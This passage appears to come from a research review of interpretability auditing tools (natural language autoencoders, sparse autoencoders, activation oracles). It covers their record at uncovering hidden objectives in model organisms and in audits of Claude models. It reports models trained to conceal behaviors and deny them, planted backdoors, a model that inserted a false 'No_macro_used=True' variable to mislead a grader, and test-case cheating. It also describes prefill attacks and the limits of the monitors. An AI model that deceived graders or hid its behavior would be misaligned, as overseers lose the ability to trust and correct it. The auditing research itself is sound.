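| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | More wins | No reliable gain |
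| Pretraining data only | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the organism to show one of its quirks, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some descriptions referred to the quirk as one of the "known reward model biases", or used similar wording. These mentions were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where Marks and colleagues had also found their two features.

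Agents with the SAE found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the concept that connects them. A human auditor with the same SAE might have looked at several such features and guessed the connection. The agents recognized that the model had strange habits but did not work out that it was exploiting what it had read about reward models.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. An agent can ask for a few recipes and see that the model adds chocolate, without reading activations. The NLA helped with the next step, explaining why the same model both puts chocolate in omelettes and discourages people from seeing a doctor.

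Searching the training data was also effective, however. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often queried "reward model" and found the synthetic documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction in this condition. Agents did worse when they could also search the fine-tuning data. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from fine-tuning, so they mostly searched there and missed the documents. In this full-data condition, the NLA may therefore have helped partly by leading agents to a better query.

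A win rate of 12 to 15 percent also means that most audits with an NLA failed. If each run had an independent 13 percent chance of success, an auditor who ran ten audits would have about a 75 percent chance of getting at least one correct report, but would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

### What the NLA's weights already contained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized the NLA from the organism itself, so its weights already contained information about the fictitious paper. The SAE started without that information, and none of its training texts mentioned the paper.

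This leaves two explanations for the NLA's success. The activations may have represented reward-model bias, which the verbalizer put into words, or they may have represented only chocolate in a recipe, with the verbalizer supplying the rest from its own memory of the documents. Jakkli and colleagues found something like the second with an oracle, whose answers about the Tiananmen Square protests sometimes revealed more when it received no activations than when it did.

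Some evidence favors the first explanation. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If memory alone were responsible, the layer should have mattered less. Earlier work with SAEs had also found features for reward-model bias near the middle of this organism but not at later layers. The NLA's explanations also mentioned the concept on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", which contain no mention of chocolate to trigger the memory.

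Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out knowledge already in the organism. They used the organism's weights because an auditor of a real model would do the same, which seems reasonable. An auditor who gets a correct lead may not care whether it came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. But if it came from the weights, the NLA should be compared with easier ways of drawing out a model's knowledge. When Marks and colleagues began the organism's reply with a made-up private note about what not to mention, 11 percent of the continuations referred to reward models or to the type of training that uses them. They also had the model continue plain text about an assistant that behaves strangely, without any chat formatting, and 57 of 500 continuations revealed important information about the biases. In both cases, the researchers already knew the answer and chose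 their prompts accordingly.

Two controls would help separate the explanations. One is to feed the organism's verbalizer with activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which never saw the documents. If the verbalizer still wrote about reward-model biases, the idea would have to come from its own weights. The other is to train an NLA from the original model and use it on the organism.

The choice of layer is another problem, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose theirs because earlier SAE work had located a reward-model feature there. This helped both tools equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. The NLA's stage of training also affects how often it mentions reward models. Mentions generally became more common as it trained, but they spiked about halfway through, and the researchers cannot explain why.

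The NLA's developers also ran the experiment and set the grading rules. They added a clause to the earlier rubric because it had given too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. The clause favors the kind of evidence an NLA produces, though it fits the purpose of the test and would also have helped an agent with the right SAE feature. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, then froze it for all runs. The developers had no obvious motive to make SAEs look bad, since several of them, including Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, had also worked on the 2025 game in which SAEs did well.

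### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Measuring how often a tool works requires more than one test model. *AuditBench* trained four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests, for a total of 56 models. Half learned the behavior from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. *AuditBench* also trained every model not to confess, some on examples with the confessions edited out and others with a stricter method, KTO, that also penalized the original confessions.

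The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In one configuration it could only chat with the model, and in each of the other 12 it also had one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model in every configuration, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools did not read activations at all. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the replies:

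| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text without chat formatting, with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles did better in the easiest condition, where models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. There, the agent with an oracle beat the agent that could only chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. On models with the stricter training, the five tools that use activations (SAEs, oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering) lowered the success rate by an average of three to four percentage points.

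SAE features and the oracle both helped the agent find a behavior called Anti AI Regulation, in which the model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. On the version trained more mildly on documents, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features, and 14 with the oracle. The SAE produced features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools, which have no access to activations. This model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, so the settings may have suited it unusually well.

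Every tool that uses activations failed on another behavior, called Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

### Why a useful output may not help the agent

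The researchers had also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether their outputs contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Some tools that did well on this test didn't improve the agent's success rate, and the researchers suggest three reasons.

Agents may not use a tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to things they didn't do, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Finally, recognizing evidence for a known hypothesis is easier than coming up with the hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE tool returned a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the agent then asked generic questions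 about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

The last reason matters most for open-ended discovery. The programming feature is obviously relevant to someone who already knows the hidden behavior, but an agent that doesn't know it sees one label among many, most of which also mention something a language model might plausibly be doing. A decoder can state the behavior in a sentence, which would be harder to overlook. This is an advantage only if the sentence is true.

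The design of *AuditBench* may also have put both tools at a disadvantage. The agent couldn't choose which activations to read, because the SAE and the oracle each ran in advance on the same 50 generic prompts. The oracle answered one fixed question five times at every token. A model that is skeptical of regulation only when discussing a particular bill may have nothing unusual in its activations when it answers a question about its goals. In the NLA experiment, the agent could bring out a quirk and then read the activations there. In *AuditBench*, the oracle read layer 40 and the SAE read layer 50, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

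A stronger investigator might also get more from the same output. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of 2026, and the researchers expect that the need for hand-built support may shrink as agents improve. *AuditBench* did not test an NLA, so nobody knows whether the result on the Haiku organism would hold across its 56 models.

### Behavior that nobody planted

Production audits have no planted answer to check against, but they come closer to the real task. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why an early version sometimes replied in another language to a message written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on one message that drew a Russian reply. The descriptions mentioned Russian early on, before the word "vodka", which is the obvious clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

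They then checked five transcripts with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish and, for each one, counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began to write in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The verbalizer is therefore probably not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

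The model seemed to be picking up weak cues about the user's native language, which it could have learned to do if some training prompts were translations. Because of the timing, the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training data that fit this description.

This is the best example of an NLA leading to a real cause, but it is weaker evidence of an unexpected discovery than it first appears. In Karvonen and colleagues' guessing test, two older Claude models often named the same cause from a description of the behavior alone. An auditor could have taken a few such guesses and searched the training data for each. The NLA made one guess look much more likely, which may have saved time, but no one recorded what the auditors would have tried without it. Finding matching training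 examples also doesn't prove that they caused the behavior. Retraining the model without them would be a better test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to investigate why Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, to a mathematics problem when its own calculations kept producing 24. They already suspected that the model had memorized some problems with wrong answers, so they were using the NLA to follow up a hypothesis.

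### Hidden reasoning about graders

The other prominent cases concern what a model represents about whoever evaluates its work. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training transcript in which the model had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and put the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was considering how a grader would see the script and meant the variable to mislead that grader. The model's written output contains none of this reasoning.

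However, the false variable is visible in the script. A careful reader would see that it contradicts what the code does, and could guess that it was there to fool a checker. The NLA explanation adds the more specific claim that the model had a grader in mind. That could be an important finding, but the verbalizer might also have made the same inference as the reader.

The experiment that rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers has the same difficulty. The model never mentioned the reward in its replies. The NLA's descriptions included the reward, but anyone could read about it in the prompt. They also suggested that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, which is not in the prompt.

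Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for this kind of suspicion more widely. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, and a language model marked any that treated the situation as an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened in 16 percent of tests of destructive behavior in coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in those tests. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming skill, and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations. The grader checked for a concept that auditors already worried about, so this is closer to measurement than to discovery. Finding the suspicion in an ordinary programming benchmark was less expected, and some descriptions there even named the benchmark.

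The method also missed suspicions that the model wrote down. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA's descriptions mentioned it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model expressed it.

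### What SAE features contributed to the same audits

In the Opus 4.6 audit, automated testing showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output, and SAE features helped confirm an explanation. In one example, the user asked the model to use code to calculate a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

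The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original question onward, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the first had a stronger effect.

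An auditor could have started with the graph and reached the same conclusion, so the case doesn't show that the NLA was necessary. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the earlier calculation but, unlike the SAE, couldn't reveal how much it influenced the answer compared with the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this as a possible workflow, in which auditors use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then test them with other methods that may require more resources.

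Such cases are hard to compare because auditors write up the ones that worked. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its new models) omit what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. For example, one system card claims that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much a tool contributed to the claim beyond what the transcript already showed. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, partly because system cards deal with more sophisticated behavior than their own test did, which may be easier to read from activations.

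### What would settle the point

To count unexpected findings, researchers would first have to record what auditors expect. Before anyone uses an SAE or an NLA, several people and language models could read the transcripts and list every cause they can think of. Researchers would credit a tool only with causes that are missing from this list and later pass an independent check. Anthropic could do this in its production audits with little extra work.

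The organism experiments should give each tool to the same agent and apply it at layers chosen without knowing the answer. Each tool should also be able to read the tokens where a strange behavior occurs. One NLA should start from the organism and another from the original model. The comparison should include the prompting tools from *AuditBench* and a stored-text search such as HARP. HARP has outscored SAEs and oracles at listing a passage's topics, but it has not been tested in an audit of this kind.

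An auditing test should include some models with nothing wrong with them. Every organism described so far had a secret to find, so an agent was never wrong to assume that one existed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier problem than auditing the Haiku organism.

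The number of organisms matters more than the number of runs. Distinguishing a 13 percent success rate from a 3 percent one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 110 runs per tool, which is feasible on a single organism. But the result would hold only for that organism, and in *AuditBench* a tool's effect depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model. The most informative organisms would have objectives that no training document states. An auditor using text search or an SAE then couldn't succeed by finding a document that gives away the answer, and an NLA couldn't succeed by repeating one.

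## Abstract, distributed and nonlinear information

Agents that audited the Haiku organism with an SAE found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects chocolate to the other biases. That idea was more general than any feature in the SAE's dictionary. Auditors can also miss information that spans many tokens or several layers, that doesn't lie along a single direction, or that the model can't put into words.

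### Concepts more general than one feature

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAEs on a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features, had two features for the letter L, one active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital. Researchers call this feature splitting. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues compared a classifier that uses one feature with a classifier that uses two. Where a concept had split, the second feature typically raised the F1 score by 0.05 to 0.1. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

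An auditor who sees both L features can easily group them, but splitting can do more harm to a ranking. In the invented example of the financial advice model, the gold feature rose by 1.5 after fine-tuning and ranked first by a wide margin. Suppose a larger dictionary had split it into 15 features, for coins, mining shares and so on, each active in a fifteenth of the replies. Each would then rise by only 0.1 on average, the same as the "End of a sentence" feature.

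The other problem, feature absorption, is harder to notice. The same SAE family has a feature that looks like "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on the word "short", even though Gemma can spell that word. A feature for "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a small "starts with S" component. This component is only about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong on that token, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, Gemma's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

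The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Every "short" starts with S, so a separate feature for the letter adds nothing on that token. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the penalty is on the sum of feature strengths. Using two features of strength 1 gives a penalty of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Under TopK, the single feature uses one slot instead of two. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case and reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one when another occurred only alongside it.

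They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. An auditor therefore can't treat an inactive feature as proof that the concept is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out. Absorption matters less for discovery than for detection, because the S feature is still active on enough words to suggest the concept. It is most dangerous when a general feature doesn't activate in the cases an auditor cares about. For example, a deception feature might be inactive when a model deliberately fails a test, if a narrower feature for failing tests has absorbed it.

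A decoder has no fixed list of concepts to split, and it can name an idea at any level of generality. For example, the NLA for the Haiku organism connected the chocolate to "known reward model biases". But a decoder can also be too general, and vague answers are already a common complaint about oracles.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Splitting and absorption put information in unexpected places, but an SAE can also miss a concept entirely, as happened with the Haiku organism when the SAE wasn't trained on the synthetic documents. In a more controlled experiment, Lamsiyah and colleagues used artificial data with 128 known features to test a training method that relies on assumptions about how often features occur. The SAE recovered all of the features when those assumptions covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9 percent, or about five, when they didn't.

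The experiment varied assumptions about frequency, not the texts, so it is only an analogy for a real training corpus. But a concept that is common in the audited model's data and nearly absent from the SAE's would create a similar mismatch. Choosing texts that include more of a rare concept can help, but whoever chooses them must already suspect what is missing, so this approach is of little use for open-ended discovery.

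Even a well-trained dictionary leaves an error, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction:

e = x − x̂

Researchers who experiment on SAE features often add this error back so that the rest of the model runs as usual. The model may therefore depend on information that the features don't capture. Engels and colleagues, cited by Chanin and colleagues, found that part of the error can't be broken down linearly, so adding more directions to the dictionary may not recover it. An auditor can still calculate the error's size for every activation and look more closely where it is unusually large.

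NLAs leave an error too, and an auditor can measure it with the reconstructor, but its size doesn't reveal what the description left out.

### Signals that extend over many tokens

An SAE encodes each token separately, so the auditor has to combine the results. An ordinary NLA also describes one activation at a time, so its user has to choose which activations to read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much this choice matters on twelve Taboo organisms, made by training four models to conceal the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. If positions were independent, an auditor who read ten at random would have a 78 to 96 percent chance of seeing the word at least once.

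The standard NLA in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one activation from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. In a modified version, the verbalizer also receives a weighted average of all earlier activations at that layer, with weights learned in training. This made it better at judging when a passage of prose was written, but made little difference on the other tests. The result is plausible because clues to a passage's period are often scattered over many words.

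They also tried a simpler version that receives twelve consecutive activations. It did better on the same test, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying scores well under the training objective. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. More activations can therefore make text inversion easier. Based on their test scores, Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem yet.

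The third option is mean pooling, which replaces a window of activations with their average, mainly to reduce the number of descriptions. The researchers tested it on two kinds of secret. The first was the secret word of a Taboo model, which the descriptions mention far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. The second was a value that Qwen had made up. The researchers built 62 tasks in which Qwen had to look up an identifier, a citation or a status with a broken tool, and kept only the cases in which it reliably invented the missing value without admitting it. They then checked whether the descriptions indicated that the value was invented, with phrases such as "mock license records".

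Recovery of the secret word fell steadily as the window widened. Detection of the fabrication rose until the window was longer than the fabricated passage, then fell. Some arithmetic for a window of 16 tokens shows why. Suppose each activation contains a signal of size 1, at one token or at all of them, plus noise that varies independently between tokens. Averaging divides the total signal by 16 but divides the typical size of the noise only by √16, or 4, because random errors partly cancel:

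| Where the signal is present | Signal after averaging | Noise after averaging | Signal relative to noise, compared with one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1/16 | 1/4 | A quarter |
| All 16 tokens | 1 | 1/4 | Four times |

More generally, if the signal covers m tokens and the window covers w, the ratio of signal to noise changes by a factor of

min(w, m) / √w

For a fabrication that covers 20 tokens, this factor is 4 with a window of 16. It falls to 2.5 with a window of 64 and 1.25 with a window of 256, because most of the window lies outside the fabrication. Real activations at neighboring tokens are correlated, so averaging them removes less noise than in this calculation.

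The direction of both results fits the arithmetic, but the fabrication scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare versions of the NLA. The test measures how pooling affects the signal. It doesn't show that the NLA reveals something hidden, because a person reading the transcript could also notice that the tool was broken.

Another version, trained on windows of up to 256 tokens, lost less performance on the secret words when windows were wide. Auditors would still have to choose a window size. If they don't know what they are looking for, they can't know how many tokens it covers, so they would need to try several sizes.

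### Signals that appear only at some layers

A token's activations can contain different information at different layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. They read its activations with a Jacobian lens, which ranks vocabulary words by how much an activation, on average, raises the model's chance of producing them now or later. At one token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers only the rest of "crookedly". Gurnee and colleagues could see the whole calculation because they read many layers, but a tool that read only one might have found just a single step.

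This may help explain why the NLA that read the Haiku organism just before its middle layer mentioned reward-model bias, while those that read it two-thirds of the way through named only individual biases. The model may use the general concept to decide what to do, and its later layers may then mostly represent the decision, such as adding chocolate. Gurnee and colleagues observed a similar shift in Sonnet 4.5, from representing abstract concepts to representing the coming output, but only in the final layers.

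The concept could also still be present at the later layer but account for too little of the variance to be worth mentioning. The lack of an SAE feature for it at later layers doesn't rule this out, because training on squared error gives SAEs the same bias. Whatever the reason, the result is awkward for auditors, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also chose a depth two-thirds of the way through the model for the three Claude NLAs in their main tests.

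Depth also seems to matter for interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their rabbit-to-mouse edit by replacing the model's activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse". Its NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, possibly because the layer was poorly matched.

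Bazzani and Mossing noticed that the standard NLA recovered six Taboo words, including "snow" and "flag", more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. To avoid choosing a layer, they gave the verbalizer the activations from all 28 layers between 8 and 35. This multi-layer version was better at finding these words and at naming concepts they had added to layer 12, and its other scores were about the same or better. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, and having it rebuild more layers brought no clear benefit.

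Some evidence suggests that later layers are easier to read on average. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a decoder on six layers of Qwen3-4B and scored how closely its text matched a reference text. The middle and late layers scored slightly better, and layer 27 scored best. The best layer on average can still be a poor one for a particular secret, so these scores are consistent with the results on the six Taboo words.

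SAE users also have to choose a layer, because a standard SAE reads only one. They can run SAEs on several layers, but then have to work out which features in different SAEs represent the same thing. Information can also move to another token between layers. In Gemma 2 2B, attention has copied a word's first letter to the last token of the prompt by about layer 17. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the activation at the word after that layer had little effect on the answer.

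### Information that isn't a direction

A model may represent something without giving it a direction of its own. Suppose one direction represents a user's claim to be a doctor, and another represents writing that sounds like a doctor's. A mismatch occurs when exactly one of them is active:

| Claim | Style | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

No weighted sum of the two features can detect the mismatch. Whatever weights an auditor chooses, the average score of the two "yes" cases equals the average score of the two "no" cases, so no threshold can separate them. An SAE could show both features, and a person reading their labels could infer the mismatch. A decoder is a nonlinear network, so it could write that the user doesn't sound like a doctor. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the model or the decoder had made the comparison.

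Quantities can cause a different problem because a model may represent them along a curve, such as one where each point stands for the model's estimate of its position in a line of text. An SAE can cover this curve with many features, each active over a short range of positions, but the auditor has to realize that these features belong together. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer designs that learn whole subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. An auditor using them still has to decide which kind of structure to look for.

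Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be able to read nonlinear information that SAEs and linear probes miss. One early result gives little support for this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev tested the decoder from the interim report on cycle-consistent oracles by using its descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000, which succeeded 95.7 percent of the time. Yet linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify an activation and still omit the property an auditor wants to know.

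### Knowledge that a model can't report

What a model can report depends partly on how the question is worded. Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B uses but can't report reliably. They collected 849 English essays by writers with nine different first languages, 996 prose excerpts from 1700 to 1920, and 901 blog posts by people in three age groups, and removed texts that revealed the answer. They then asked Qwen to name the writer's first language, the period or the age group, using 32 wordings of the question. In one condition Qwen read the text itself, and in the other only NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions.

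Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This is good evidence that an activation can contain information that the model doesn't report when it reads the text. It also helps explain the Russian reply, since Qwen's activations evidently carry clues to a writer's first language.

Some of the improvement may come from the warm start, which used summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Qwen. The clue must still be in the activation, but Qwen may never have drawn the conclusion itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate when it just read the texts, so an auditor of Qwen would do better to use Opus that way. An auditor of the strongest models may have no better model to read the texts, but these questions no longer work as tests for such models, because a model like Opus can answer them.

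Longer training doesn't always help the NLA report such knowledge. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. For most of the next 400 steps, the NLAs kept getting better at identifying secret words and added concepts. But they stopped improving at determining a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They got worse at identifying the period of a prose excerpt and at mentioning a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas, for a mathematics problem that Qwen had to answer immediately.

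Reconstruction continued to improve while these two scores fell, so the NLA was getting better at what its training rewarded. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that explain more of the activation displaced useful facts. A description has limited space, and the period of a book may contribute less to the reconstruction than an exact quotation. For the tests that stayed flat, they think the activations may contain no more information. An auditor who saved several versions of the NLA during training could use both an early and a late version to read the same activation.

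### A small part that the model can talk about

Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate the representations that a model can report from the rest. Their Jacobian lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction. They call whatever a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express together the J-space. When they split Sonnet 4.5's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, the part inside contained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

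Researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the rest of the representation at the same overall strength. The smaller effect disappeared when they prevented the rest of the representation from changing the J-space in later layers.

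Models also use information that never enters the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing among the lens's top words. When the researchers used the same passage but asked when its events took place, "past" did appear. Anthropic also reports that the model could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar when its J-space was blocked.

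This matters for any tool trained on reconstruction. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of an activation's variance, so an SAE or NLA could in principle miss all of it and still explain 90 percent. Variance is a poor guide to what affects a model's answers. NLAs have an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, so if the proportions are similar in the models concerned, their descriptions must also help the reconstructor recover much of the variance outside the J-space. The descriptions needn't state that information directly, since the reconstructor can infer, for example, the past tense from "historical novel".

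### Concepts that need several words

A more basic limitation of the Jacobian lens is that it names only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", Llama 3.1 8B should first represent the concept of a black hole. The lens returned "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would get the same direction.

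One method takes the highest-ranked words from a lens, such as the Jacobian lens, and has the model extend them into phrases, using the original prompt as context. It then runs the model on each phrase placed in a fixed, unrelated text, records the activations, and scores how well they match the activation under study. On 2,400 sentences with an unstated concept, the right phrase reached the top ten at some layer 36.6 percent of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with a related lens. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7 percent. All three figures are averages over five models.

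When Gong and colleagues themselves added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten between 80.2 and 98.8 percent of the time. So recognizing a concept is much easier than proposing one, and proposing concepts is also the main difficulty of open-ended discovery. The method draws on the prompt for its proposals, so an unstated concept with no connection to the text would be even harder to find.

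Oracles and NLAs output whole sentences, so they can express phrases. An SAE feature can also represent "black hole", which no single token expresses, if the dictionary contains such a feature and someone labels it correctly.

### Oracles with a blind spot

A decoder can also fail to report a concept that is present and easy to name. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. One might expect an oracle that had trained on the "moon" model to be especially good at finding "moon". It was worse than the others. These are the results for models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the word game:

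| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word recovered | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The information did reach the oracle. A probe on its activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, but the oracle didn't output it. When the researchers removed the oracle's additional weights from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. They also made a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and an oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

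The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout its training but never part of the answer. If so, auditors should be careful about training an oracle on the model they are auditing, because it might learn to ignore the trait that sets that model apart. However, Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

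The original activation oracles avoided the problem because they trained on activations from the unmodified model. But training on altered models doesn't always cause it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained an NLA on the differences between the activations of Taboo models and their originals, and it became better at naming the secret words of models it hadn't trained on. Subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common, so an NLA that ignored the secret would have less to reconstruct the difference from.

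### A trigger the model can't state

A backdoor could be even harder to read. This is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. A model can learn to react to the trigger without learning to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such a model may be unable to state its trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it. They call the concern speculative and are unsure whether an NLA would reveal such information.

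An SAE could help an auditor find the trigger even if the model has no words for it. If the auditor compares replies that show the strange behavior with ordinary ones, a feature for the trigger might stand out, and its top-activating examples might show what the inputs have in common. The auditor would still need some inputs that contain the trigger and a dictionary with a feature for it. Given the same activations, a verbalizer might describe only the topic of the conversation.

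Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this has not seemed to be an obstacle in their audits so far. But an audit could miss such a trigger without anyone noticing, so the better test is to plant backdoors that a probe or an SAE can detect, then count how many an NLA describes.

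## False leads and how they are checked

A tool can also point to something that isn't there. With an SAE, the mistake is usually in a feature's label, which may be wrong or too broad, while a decoder may produce a sentence that corresponds to nothing in the activation.

A single description can mix good and bad claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the couplet about the carrot, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit, which later tests supported, but also quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. This is a reason to judge claims one at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. That paper counts a claim as faithful only if it is both true of the activation and grounded in it.

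### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

People usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but an auditor may encounter it at any strength. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested how much of a feature's activation range makes sense to a reader. They showed a judge five short passages, four that activate a feature about equally strongly and one that doesn't activate it, and asked the judge to identify the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

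The researchers themselves judged 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time overall, and 78 percent when the other passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. They were right more than 80 percent of the time on a third of the features and less than 30 percent of the time on one in seven. Their accuracy was lower when the passages activated the feature more weakly, but it stayed above chance.

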